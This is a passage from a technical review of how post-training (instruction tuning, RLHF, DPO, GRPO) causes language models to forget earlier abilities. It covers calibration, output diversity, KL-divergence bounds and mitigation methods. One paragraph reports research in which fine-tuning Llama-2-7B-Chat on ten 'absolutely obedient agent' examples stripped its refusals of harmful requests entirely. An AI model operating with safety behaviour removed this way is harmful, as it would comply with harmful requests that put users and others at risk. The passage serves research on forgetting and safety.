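Instruction tuning made the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model forget 8.2% of the test, but backward transfer was 11.0%, so an average would show only an improvement. Intellect-2, a reasoning model that the team suspects hardly differs from its starting point, had 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% backward transfer. These two figures give a rough idea of how much of the other results could be noise.

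Losses varied by subject. After instruction tuning, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model lost 25% in the culture category but only 7% in maths, where backward transfer was 19%. The culture category has only two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films, so a large loss there is weak evidence about cultural knowledge in general.

Studies of continual learning, which train models on one task after another, often report severe forgetting. The mapping study found much less in ordinary pipelines, probably because they mix many kinds of data. The last two rows of the table fit this explanation, since models trained on maths or code alone forgot more than models trained on a broad mix. But the released models also differ in size, recipe and starting point, so the comparison doesn't prove that breadth is the cause. Models trained by supervised learning and by reinforcement learning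 forgot similar amounts, but the same differences make that result hard to interpret. None of the pairs isolates the effect of training against a learned reward model.

Harmon's team also tested whether merging could restore lost abilities. They took a weighted average of the parameters before and after training, and compared the results with how far training had moved the parameters. They measured this drift as the length of the change divided by the length of the original parameter vector. OpenThinker-7B had a drift of 1.8%, and merging improved it slightly overall. OpenThinker3-7B had a drift of about 20%, and merging it with its starting model produced a model that often repeated words without ever giving an answer. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had a drift of 87%, and its merged versions lost abilities relative to both of the models being merged. Measuring drift before trying a merge takes little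 computation, but the study tested too few models to show where the safe limit lies.

### Preference training and model size

Anthropic provided early evidence on learned rewards in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The team trained models with up to 52 billion parameters against a reward model fitted to human comparisons, then tested them on benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and story completion. The smaller models got worse on many of these benchmarks, which the team called a severe alignment tax. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no solved examples and performed about the same as before when it contained some.

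Coding followed the same pattern, although the preference data contained hardly any code. The 52-billion-parameter model wrote correct programs somewhat more often after preference training, but giving the original code model a suitable prompt worked slightly better. The training therefore probably made existing skills easier to use instead of adding new ones.

Model size may not be the whole explanation. Bai and colleagues collected their comparisons with 52-billion-parameter models, so the answers in the data were less typical of the small models. Their multiple-choice format also tended to help large models and hurt small ones. Because they reported average accuracy, their results don't show how many questions the large models stopped answering correctly. At about the same time, OpenAI's InstructGPT team mixed pretraining data into reinforcement learning to prevent regressions on benchmarks.

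Newer results on model size are mixed, so a developer can't assume that a large model is safe from forgetting. In the mapping study, forgetting from instruction tuning was 8.5% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 6.7% for the 32-billion-parameter one. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent effect of size in seven models with up to 80 billion parameters.

### Confidence and variety

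Two properties can get worse while accuracy rises. One is calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. To calculate it, a developer groups answers by the probability the model gave them, measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group.

Suppose a model is 90% confident in half of its answers and gets 88% of them right, and is 60% confident in the rest and gets 62% of those right. Its accuracy is 75% and its calibration error is 2 points. If training leaves it 98% confident in every answer and 78% of them are right, its accuracy rises by 3 points but its calibration error rises to 20 points. Users can also no longer use the model's confidence to decide which answers to check, because it is the same for all of them.

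The other property is the variety of its answers, which preference training can reduce for the same reason. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often and 60% of labellers prefer the first. The Bradley-Terry model turns this into a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Under the ideal policy from the first section, the odds of the first answer are exp(0.41/λ), so the policy gives that answer 60% of the time at λ = 1, 88% at λ = 0.2 and 98% at λ = 0.1. A weak KL penalty therefore turns a slim majority among labellers into near-certainty in the model. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) makes this argument for both RLHF and DPO, and concludes that such models will be highly confident whether or not they are right.

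Measurements broadly agree that instruction tuning and RLHF worsen calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that pretrained models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and become less so after this training, even when accuracy improves. Part of the effect comes from the chat format, since instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) tries to improve on. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, fitted on held-out questions, which lowers the model's confidence without changing its preferred answer. But if training has erased the difference between sure and unsure answers, rescaling cannot restore it.

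In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked how varied the answers were across the training stages of three versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published a checkpoint after every stage. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The reinforcement learning stage used verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. The table shows the change in variety at each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

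| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

The Think version lost most of its variety when it learned to imitate reasoning written by just two other models. For Instruct, whose fine-tuning data came from more sources, DPO also removed a substantial share of its variety. RL-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, kept nearly all of its variety. These results provide little evidence about reinforcement learning with a learned reward, but *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which RLHF with PPO made summaries more alike, both for the same post and across different posts.

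Some of the drop in variety is harmless because it comes from the model giving fewer wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on correct answers only. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the drop remained, so most of it was a loss of variety among correct answers. On a set of short programming tasks, only 38% remained. In creative writing, variety fell by 63%, yet an automatic judge rated the trained models' stories above the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time. Whether that is better for users depends on whether they want one good story or several different ones.

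A model can solve as many problems as before even when its answers become less varied. After Bai's team tuned the sampling settings separately for each model, their fine-tuned 52-billion-parameter code model solved more problems than it had before fine-tuning, even when both versions had 100 attempts at each problem.

### Lost ability or changed behaviour

A wrong answer on a test may mean the model no longer knows something, or that it now responds differently. Thede and colleagues separate what a model can do with a good prompt, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions about the form of its answers. They trained models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on legal or medical data and measured changes relative to each starting model. After legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 0.4% on a knowledge test and 0.7% on instruction following, but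 its results in other languages fell by 16.4%.

The largest changes were in default behaviour. After supervised fine-tuning on legal data, Gemma models responded to incomplete requests 55% less often and wrote answers that were 39% less wordy. DPO changed the models much less, and when it followed fine-tuning it often reversed part of the damage. GRPO, tested on medium-sized models, changed them about as little as DPO on average but made some worse at following a required format. In the study, such drift counts as forgetting when it goes in the wrong direction, but which direction is wrong depends on the product. For some products, giving shorter answers or refusing to guess at missing details may be an improvement.

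Knowledge tests can also mislead when training changes how a model presents its answers. Harmon and colleagues found that models trained on code sometimes stored the correct answer in a variable and printed it, so the scoring program missed it. Others answered with a number when the test asked for a letter. In a first test, the pretrained code models seemed to have forgotten a great deal, but much of the apparent loss disappeared when the prompt included a few solved examples. Using another language model to extract the answers also reduced the apparent losses of one badly affected maths model. Both checks take little effort and belong at the start of any audit, with the same prompts and scoring for the models before and after training.

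If the answers are still wrong, brief retraining can test whether the knowledge survives. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) taught a small model the biographies of 100,000 invented people and trained it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on 20,000 new people, accuracy on the original questions dropped from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. Retraining the model for one epoch on half of the old questions restored accuracy on the other half to nearly 100%. The same retraining restored it to 96% when done at the end of the new training.

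This test depends on the split, which kept the tested facts out of the retraining questions, so the model could only have got them from memory. A general skill such as maths is harder to test this way, because practice on some problems teaches the model to solve others. A useful control is to give the same retraining to a similar model that never had the skill. If that model improves just as quickly, the test has shown fast learning rather than a hidden ability. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) suggests that 50 to 100 examples and one to three epochs are often enough to reverse a loss of access.

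Zheng's team saw a similar reversal in safety behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that cast it as an absolutely obedient agent cut its rate of resisting harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Further fine-tuning on ten examples of refusals brought the rate back to about 99%. The model had evidently kept the ability to refuse, but it was unsafe to deploy until the repair, so losing access to knowledge can be as serious for users as losing the knowledge itself.

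A model can stop giving facts it still retains. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traces this to a shift that affects all the old facts at once. Suppose the model gives the correct old answer a logit of 5, another old answer 3 and the best new answer 2. If training on new facts adds 4 to every new answer's logit, the best new answer wins with 6. The correct answer still beats the other old one, so removing the shift restores it. Lasting damage comes from slower changes to individual facts, which might lower the correct answer's own logit from 5 to 2, below the other old answer's 3.

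In one set of experiments, a small model's recall of old facts collapsed, partly recovered as it learned new facts, and then slowly declined, although the model never saw the old facts again. The same happened in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model, when the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned details. When the new facts were about real products, recall did not recover on its own. Removing a single direction from the change in each weight matrix restored most of it, so much of the loss came from the model failing to access facts it still stored.

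Both studies used supervised training, mostly on facts, and Palit and colleagues expect natural recovery to be weaker on real data. No one has shown the same collapse and recovery in training against a reward model. If it occurs there, stopping a run early could leave the old abilities at their lowest point, so it is worth testing them at several checkpoints, including one or two after the planned stop.

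## Predicting when reinforcement learning will forget

In most direct comparisons, reinforcement learning makes a model forget less than supervised fine-tuning does. The usual explanation is that the policy learns from its own answers, so it changes little more than the new task requires. But reinforcement learning has also caused substantial forgetting, especially when the new task was hard for the starting model or rewarded answers that would be wrong on earlier tasks. All the studies below that measured forgetting used verifiable rewards, so applying their findings to learned reward models is partly an inference.

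### The evidence for less forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on maths, chemistry questions and tool use. They also trained OpenVLA-7B, a robot-control model, to pick up a can in simulation. For each task they compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They measured forgetting by testing the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, in areas such as general knowledge, common sense and coding, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

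Because a model that learns little also forgets little, the team trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. With reinforcement learning, accuracy on the new task rose while earlier abilities hardly changed. With supervised fine-tuning, earlier abilities clearly declined as accuracy on the new task rose, and in maths even a small gain came with a large decline. Supervised fine-tuning had the same trade-off on the chemistry questions in models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

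Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern in four Llama and Qwen models. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, a game of combining given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. The supervised data were correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For the two larger models, the table shows the gain on the trained task and the average drop on the other tasks, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

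| Model and trained task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

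Supervised fine-tuning improved instruction following more than GRPO did, but on the other two tasks GRPO improved performance about as much or more, with almost no loss elsewhere. Some of the supervised losses may reflect changed behaviour rather than lost ability. After supervised training on Countdown, the Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 41.6% to 0.0%, probably because the model no longer answered ordinary requests in a suitable form. After GRPO on the same task, the win rate was 42.0%.

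### Why learning from the policy's own answers limits the change

Suppose a policy gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another correct answer 10% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. It can reach perfect accuracy in many ways. If it drops the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in their old proportions, it gives them 75% and 25% of the time, and its KL divergence from the starting policy is log(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats. If it always gives the rarer correct answer, it is just as accurate, but the divergence is log(1/0.1), or 2.3 nats. Supervised data from another model might contain only the rarer answer, and training on that data to imitate it would lead to the more distant solution.

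The first solution is the closest possible one. Let p be the starting policy's probability of a correct answer, and let π_c be the starting policy restricted to correct answers. For any policy π that is always correct,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = KL(π ‖ π_c) + log(1/p).

The first term is zero only when π equals π_c, so perfect accuracy requires at least log(1/p) nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest perfectly accurate policy that the model can represent. However, the proof assumes that each step fits the successful samples completely, and it requires a family of policies simpler than a neural network.

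Ordinary gradient steps end up slightly further away. Under the update rule from the first section, the logit of the more common correct answer initially grows three times as fast as that of the less common one. By the time accuracy reaches 99%, the more common answer is about 24 times as likely as the other, instead of three times. The KL divergence is about 1.0 nats, which is still close to the minimum.

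Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised fine-tuning in that it lowers the probability of poor answers and often includes a KL penalty. To separate these effects, Shenfeld's team trained models on the chemistry questions with two further methods. One sampled answers from the current policy and trained only on the correct ones, and it forgot about as little as GRPO. The other learned from fixed pairs of correct and incorrect answers, and it behaved like supervised fine-tuning. Sampling answers from the current policy therefore mattered more than training on incorrect ones.

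Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion by removing parts of GRPO. Removing the KL penalty left the balance between learning and forgetting about the same, except when Llama models learned instruction following. When they replaced the advantage with the raw reward, the policy learned less but usually still forgot little. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but credited the way it computes advantages. Chen and colleagues' results count against that explanation.

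Training on answers from a slightly outdated policy can still limit forgetting. When Chen's team fine-tuned models on correct answers sampled from the starting policy before training, the models forgot a lot. When the team sampled new answers at the start of each epoch, the models forgot little or nothing and matched supervised fine-tuning on the new task. Sampling once per epoch is useful for developers who can't sample new answers at every step.

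### Forward and reverse KL

These results seem to conflict with a common view of the two training methods. If the supervised data come from the ideal policy π_best, the supervised loss is the average of −log π over its answers, which equals

KL(π_best ‖ π) + a constant.

This is the forward KL divergence. The reinforcement learning objective from the first section can be rewritten as

−λ · KL(π ‖ π_best) + a constant,

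so maximising it minimises the reverse KL divergence.

The direction of the KL divergence matters when the policy cannot match the ideal exactly. Suppose the ideal policy gives answers A and B 49.95% of the time each and a bad answer C 0.1% of the time. A narrow policy gives A 99% of the time, B 0.9% and C 0.1%, while a broad policy gives each answer a third of the time. Forward KL heavily penalises a policy for rarely giving an answer that the ideal policy often gives, so it is 1.66 nats for the narrow policy and 0.40 for the broad one. Reverse KL heavily penalises a policy for often giving an answer that the ideal policy rarely gives, so it is 0.64 nats for the narrow policy and 1.67 for the broad one.

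Reverse KL thus tolerates a policy that drops some good answers. Chen and colleagues show with a simple simulation that whether this makes reinforcement learning forget more depends on the policy's shape. The ideal distribution has two peaks, an old one at −3 with 75% of the probability, representing earlier knowledge, and a new one at 3.5 with the other 25%, representing the new task.

In the first version, the policy is a single bell curve that starts near the old peak, so it has to move away from that peak to cover the new one. By the time its overlap with the new peak has risen by 0.9, its overlap with the old peak has fallen less with forward KL (0.64) than with reverse KL (0.70), as the common view predicts.

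In the second version, the policy already has two peaks, at −3.5 and 0.5. Reverse KL moves the second peak to the new target and leaves the first almost unchanged. Forward KL, which uses samples only from the new target, also takes probability away from the first peak, and the overlap there falls by 0.12. The team considers this version closer to a language model, which can already do many different things.

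The simulation illustrates a possible mechanism but does not prove it. Its ideal distribution includes the old peak, whereas the reward in a real run covers only the new prompts. The forward version also used a learning rate 15 times as high, because it failed to learn the new peak at the lower rate. When the team moved the new target further from the policy's second peak, reverse KL began to damage the old peak too. Reinforcement learning may therefore protect earlier abilities less when the new task is far from anything the model can already do.

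### How well KL divergence predicts forgetting

If a small change explains the low forgetting, KL divergence should predict how much a model forgets. Shenfeld's team used a small image classifier so that they could run hundreds of tests. They trained it on pictures of digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as correct for an even image, so the task had many solutions. They measured forgetting on the clothing pictures.

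The best predictor of forgetting was KL(π_ref ‖ π), measured on the new task's images. A quadratic curve in it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and the same curve fitted both training methods. The reverse divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), explained 93%, while measures of how far the parameters had moved explained only 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence on the new task explained 71%. Shenfeld's paper calls KL(π_ref ‖ π) the forward KL as well, but this divergence compares the policy with its starting point rather than with an ideal policy.

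The small task also allowed a direct test of the explanation. For each image, the team calculated the label probabilities that stayed closest to the starting model while allowing only correct labels. Supervised fine-tuning on labels with these probabilities caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In another test, supervised fine-tuning on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore seems to depend more on what the policy learns to output than on which algorithm trains it.

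Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52 across their models, methods and tasks, or about 27% of the variation. A small Qwen model trained on answers to knowledge questions that it had generated before training had a divergence of 3.0 but lost 14.0 points on other tasks. A small Llama model trained on Countdown with GRPO had a divergence of 70.6 and lost nothing. KL divergence can help compare runs on the same task, but a value that is safe for one task may be harmful for another.

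### Tasks on which reinforcement learning forgot

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that earlier tests were too easy. Lai's team, for example, used datasets released two to seven years before the model, so its pretraining data may have included similar material. Luo's team instead chose five 2025 datasets on which the starting model did poorly. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which take images and text, on medical images, maze navigation, geometry, visual puzzles and financial charts, in that order. The rewards came from rules that checked the answers, with a penalty for very short ones.

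The table shows the average accuracy just after each task and at the end of the sequence. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that limits updates based on the probability of the whole answer instead of each token. CPO is the team's method.

| Model and training | Just after learning | At the end | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, supervised | 62.77 | 40.30 | 22.47 |
| 4B, GRPO | 59.34 | 48.46 | 10.88 |
| 4B, GRPO with KL penalty | 58.67 | 52.15 | 6.52 |
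| 4B, GSPO | 70.07 | 55.93 | 14.14 |
| 4B, CPO | 69.73 | 67.32 | 2.41 |
| 2B, supervised | 57.53 | 35.33 | 22.20 |
| 2B, GRPO | 55.90 | 44.29 | 11.61 |
| 2B, GRPO with KL penalty | 48.82 | 42.32 | 6.50 |
| 2B, GSPO | 64.70 | 49.89 | 14.81 |
| 2B, CPO | 65.34 | 53.82 | 11.52 |

Models trained with reinforcement learning still forgot less than those trained with supervised fine-tuning, but they forgot far more than in the earlier studies. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is not entirely even, because the supervised models had to answer directly while the others could reason first. The 4B model also got worse outside the five tasks, with its average on eleven other image benchmarks falling from 59.5 before training to 53.1 after GRPO and 50.9 after GSPO.

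More than half of the loss on the five tasks came from navigation, where accuracy fell from 46.1% to 15.3% with GRPO and from 85.9% to 43.2% with GSPO. On the other four tasks, scores fell by an average of about 6 points with GRPO. A navigation route counts as correct only if every step is right, so a small loss of skill can lower the score a lot. If each step is independent, a drop from 95% to 90% accuracy per step reduces the share of ten-step routes completed from 60% to 35%.

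The KL penalty reduced forgetting at both sizes, but it also slowed learning. It raised the 4B model's final accuracy by 3.7 points. The 2B model learned so much less with the penalty that its final accuracy fell by 2 points.

### Why drift on the old task matters

A standard KL penalty measures drift only on the current task's prompts, so it can miss changes on other prompts. Suppose a model already answers most chart questions with a bare number, and training on those questions teaches it to answer everything that way. The divergence on chart questions is small, but the model's responses to essay requests have changed completely. Luo and colleagues therefore bound forgetting by the divergence on the old task's prompts.

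Let P be the old policy's distribution over answers to one old prompt, and Q the new policy's. Let B be the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward. The average reward can fall by at most B times the largest difference between P and Q in the probability of any set of answers. This largest difference is the total variation distance, and Pinsker's inequality limits it to √(KL(P ‖ Q)/2). Hence

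loss on one prompt ≤ B · √(KL(P ‖ Q)/2).

The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so log(P/Q) is a sum over tokens. If answers have at most H tokens and D is the average KL divergence per token, measured on answers from the old policy, the divergence for whole answers is H · D. Averaging over prompts preserves the bound, because the average of a square root never exceeds the square root of the average. The result is

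loss on the old task ≤ B · √(H · D/2).

For B = 1 and H = 100, a per-token divergence D of 0.0002 allows a loss of up to 0.1. At D = 0.02, the bound reaches 1, which is the whole range of the reward, so it no longer limits the loss. The bound is looser for longer answers. With the 2,048 tokens that Luo's team allowed, it reaches 1 at a D of about 0.001, and guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 requires a D of about 0.00001.

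The bound shows that a policy that barely changes on old prompts cannot forget much. A policy that changes a lot may still forget little, since rewording every answer can produce a large divergence without lowering quality. The bound is therefore more useful for deciding where to measure drift than for predicting how much quality will be lost.

### Protecting the parameters that moved

Measuring drift on old tasks requires old prompts, which a developer may no longer have. CPO, the method in the table, tries to limit this drift without them. For small changes, the divergence on the old task is approximately

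½ · Σ F_k · (change in parameter k)²,

plus terms that involve pairs of parameters, which the method ignores. F_k, the Fisher information, measures how strongly parameter k affects the old policy's token probabilities. A change of 0.01 in a parameter with F = 100 adds as much divergence as a change of 0.1 in one with F = 1.

Calculating F_k also needs old data, so Luo's team instead assume that the parameters that changed most while the model learned a task matter most for it. After each task, CPO adds the 2.5% of parameters that changed most in each weight matrix to a protected set (10% for the 2B model). During later training, it applies a penalty proportional to the average absolute change in the protected parameters.

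For the 4B model, this cut the loss from 14.1 points to 2.4 while the model learned almost as much as with GSPO, on which CPO is based. The average on the eleven other benchmarks rose to 64.3, above the starting model's 59.5. Protecting a random set of parameters of the same size left the final accuracy at 56.2%, about the same as without protection, so the choice of parameters matters. Penalising squared changes raised it only to 57.4%. A squared penalty has almost no effect on tiny changes, but many of them can add up.

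CPO worked less well for the 2B model, which still lost 11.5 points but finished with higher accuracy than under any other method tested. It is also unclear why CPO works. The proof that links movement to F_k assumes plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, which rescales each parameter's steps and so weakens that link. In Shenfeld's small experiment, even parameter changes weighted by Fisher information predicted forgetting poorly. The results are good enough to justify trying CPO, but among these studies, no other group has tested it.

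### When drift on the new task is still useful

*Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Lou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that drift on the current task can be a useful signal in image and video tasks. The researchers split the 200 classes of the ImageNet-R image dataset into ten tasks and trained Qwen2-VL-2B on them in turn, with five labelled images per class. Accuracy on earlier classes fell from its best value by an average of 39.8 points with supervised fine-tuning and 20.0 points with GRPO.

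The team noticed that answers with the same reward could differ greatly in their drift from the previous task's policy. In late tasks, they took prompts on which every sampled answer was correct and tried rewarding only some of the answers. Forgetting decreased when they rewarded only answers with below-average drift and increased when they rewarded only those with above-average drift. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the team changed the drift and kept the task the same.

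RaPO turns this into a continuous bonus. It measures each answer's drift as the average per-token value of log(π/π_previous), with negative values set to zero, and adds 0.5 · exp(−20 · drift) to the reward. A drift of 0.01 gives a bonus of 0.41, and a drift of 0.1 gives 0.07. Between two correct answers, the update therefore favours the one closer to the previous policy. The bonus cannot exceed 0.5, so it cannot outweigh the full point for a correct answer.

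RaPO, which also smooths the advantage scale across tasks, reduced forgetting on ImageNet-R to 4.7 points and raised final accuracy from 74.7% to 85.9%. An ordinary KL penalty had much less effect. Removing it from GRPO raised forgetting from 20.0 to 22.9 points, a difference within the variation between runs.

RaPO measures drift only on current prompts. This seems to contradict Luo's argument, although Luo and colleagues accept that current prompts can stand in for old ones when the two are similar. Within each of Lou's task sequences, the prompts were worded almost identically and differed mainly in the classes they listed, whereas Luo's tasks ranged from mazes to financial charts. The KL penalty also reduced forgetting in Luo's runs, though it slowed learning. Drift on the new task therefore seems to be a partial guide to forgetting, and a less reliable one when tasks differ more. Neither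 group has tested the other's method, so it is unclear how well RaPO would work on Luo's sequence.

The image tasks suggest another cause of forgetting. Each prompt listed all the classes seen so far, but the correct answer during training was always one of the new classes, so the policy could earn more reward by avoiding the old class names. When Lou's team kept the classes the same and changed only the style of the images, for example from photographs to drawings, forgetting with GRPO was only 0.3 points on one dataset and 0.6 on another. Changing which answers were correct apparently caused much more forgetting than changing the image style.

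### Evidence from inside the network

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, looked for an explanation in attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and identified the heads that mattered for chemistry answers before and after training. After two epochs, the model trained with reinforcement learning still used 72.5% of the original heads, compared with 59.0% for the supervised model. The reinforcement learning model also forgot less, even though its outputs had a larger KL divergence from the starting model's.

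The team measured this divergence on the tasks the model was supposed to remember, so the result weakens the case for KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting even when it is measured on old prompts. The result does not contradict Luo's bound, which sets only an upper limit on the loss.

The evidence about the heads is weaker. The original set contained 52% of the model's heads, so two unrelated sets of that size would overlap by about half. The heads also mattered for chemistry, which was close to the new task, so the overlap provides little evidence about the parts of the network behind other abilities. Reinforcement learning started from the supervised model, not from the original one, and the study covered only one model. Shenfeld's team found a similar pattern with a broader measure. After reinforcement learning, the model's internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs had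 a similarity score of 0.94 with the original ones, compared with 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

### From verifiable to learned rewards

Shenfeld, Chen, Luo, Lou and Rojas Nunez all trained with verifiable rewards. Part of the explanation should also apply to learned reward models, because PPO, RLOO and GRPO sample from the current policy wherever the reward comes from. But the argument about the closest solution depends on all correct answers receiving the same reward.

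With a right-or-wrong reward, the policy can stop changing once it answers correctly, because the advantages are all zero when every sampled answer to a prompt is right. A reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, so the updates continue even then. Without a KL penalty, the ideal policy always gives the single highest-scoring answer. If that answer has 100 tokens and the starting policy gives each a probability of about 37%, the ideal policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is 100 nats. With a right-or-wrong reward, a policy that starts out right half the time can become right every time with a divergence of only 0.7 nats.

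A long run against a learned reward could therefore drift, and forget, much more than these studies suggest. In Gao's PPO runs without a penalty, KL divergence kept growing with the number of steps. Errors in the reward model add to the risk because they can reinforce habits, such as padding or a fixed format, that spread to other tasks. Bai's smaller models scored lower on benchmarks after training against a learned reward, but that study did not compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the same task.

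Preference training usually covers many kinds of requests, so its prompts may resemble the old tasks more than a set of maze puzzles would. If so, the KL penalty would plausibly protect earlier abilities better than it did in Luo's experiments, but this has not been tested.

### Judging the risk of a planned run

The starting policy's success rate gives a first estimate of how much the policy has to change. If it answers a prompt correctly with probability p, reaching perfect accuracy on that prompt requires a KL divergence from the starting policy of at least log(1/p) nats, which is 0.7 nats at 50% and 4.6 nats at 1%. A low success rate is therefore a reason to plan more tests of earlier abilities. A learned reward does not define a success rate, so the KL budget is a better indication of how far the policy may move.

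The developer should also check whether the new reward would favour the wrong behaviour on earlier tasks. For example, training that always rewards short answers may damage tasks that need long ones. Scoring answers to a few dozen old prompts with the new reward model can reveal such conflicts before training starts. If the new reward model gives higher scores to answers that the old standard would reject, training may still damage performance on earlier tasks even when the KL divergence on the new prompts is low.

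Measuring drift on old tasks during the run takes little computation and no labels. The developer samples answers to a few hundred old prompts once from the starting policy and stores their token probabilities. At each checkpoint, the current policy computes the probabilities of the same tokens, and the average of log(π_ref/π) over these tokens estimates D.

No fixed value of D separates safe runs from harmful ones. The bound is too loose to provide one, and the evidence on whether KL divergence predicts forgetting is mixed. A sudden rise in D, or a value well above those in earlier runs where the model kept its abilities, is a good reason to run the full tests immediately. The tests are still needed when D is low, because the stored prompts may not cover the ability that the model is losing.

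## Keeping earlier abilities and preferences

When a run damages earlier abilities, a developer can mix old data into the training, average the new weights with the old ones, or penalise drift more strongly. Each method lowers the reward somewhat, takes more computation or requires data the developer may not have. The same methods can protect trained preferences from later fine-tuning, but only if whoever does that fine-tuning applies them.

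### InstructGPT's pretraining mix

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, gave the first full account of an alignment tax and a way to reduce it. They trained GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters to follow instructions and called the trained models InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the models' outputs, and the researchers trained a six-billion-parameter reward model on the rankings. Labellers clearly preferred the trained models to GPT-3, but PPO against this reward model lowered scores on several public benchmarks. The table shows the largest model's results when each prompt included a few solved examples.

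| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO | PPO with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column comes from adding a term to the usual objective:

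E[r(x,y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + γ · E[log π(pretraining text)].

The new term raises the probability the policy gives to passages drawn at random from GPT-3's pretraining data. The team used eight of these passages for every answer the policy sampled, and set λ to 0.02 and γ to 27.8. With these settings, the SQuADv2 score recovered fully, the HellaSwag score ended above GPT-3's, and the DROP and translation scores regained about three quarters of what they had lost under PPO. Labellers liked the answers about as much as those from plain PPO.

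Without solved examples in the prompt, the DROP score fell from 27.5 to 13.1 with PPO and recovered only to 15.2 with the mix. Supervised fine-tuning alone gave 15.8, so reinforcement learning was probably not the main cause of the drop. Solved examples brought the score close to GPT-3's, so the drop may reflect a failure to answer in the benchmark's format more than a weaker ability to reason about a passage.

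The mix also undid some of the benefit of preference training. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, an automatic scorer rated 52.4% of the 1.3-billion-parameter model's answers both truthful and informative after plain PPO, but 28.5% with the mix. GPT-3 of the same size scored 19.3%. For the largest model, the mix lowered the share from 75.2% to 68.9%. Web text contains many of these misconceptions, which may explain the drop.

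The mix also does not protect a model indefinitely. When the team trained the smallest model for twice as long, its SQuADv2 and DROP scores fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below them.

### Why a larger KL penalty was not enough

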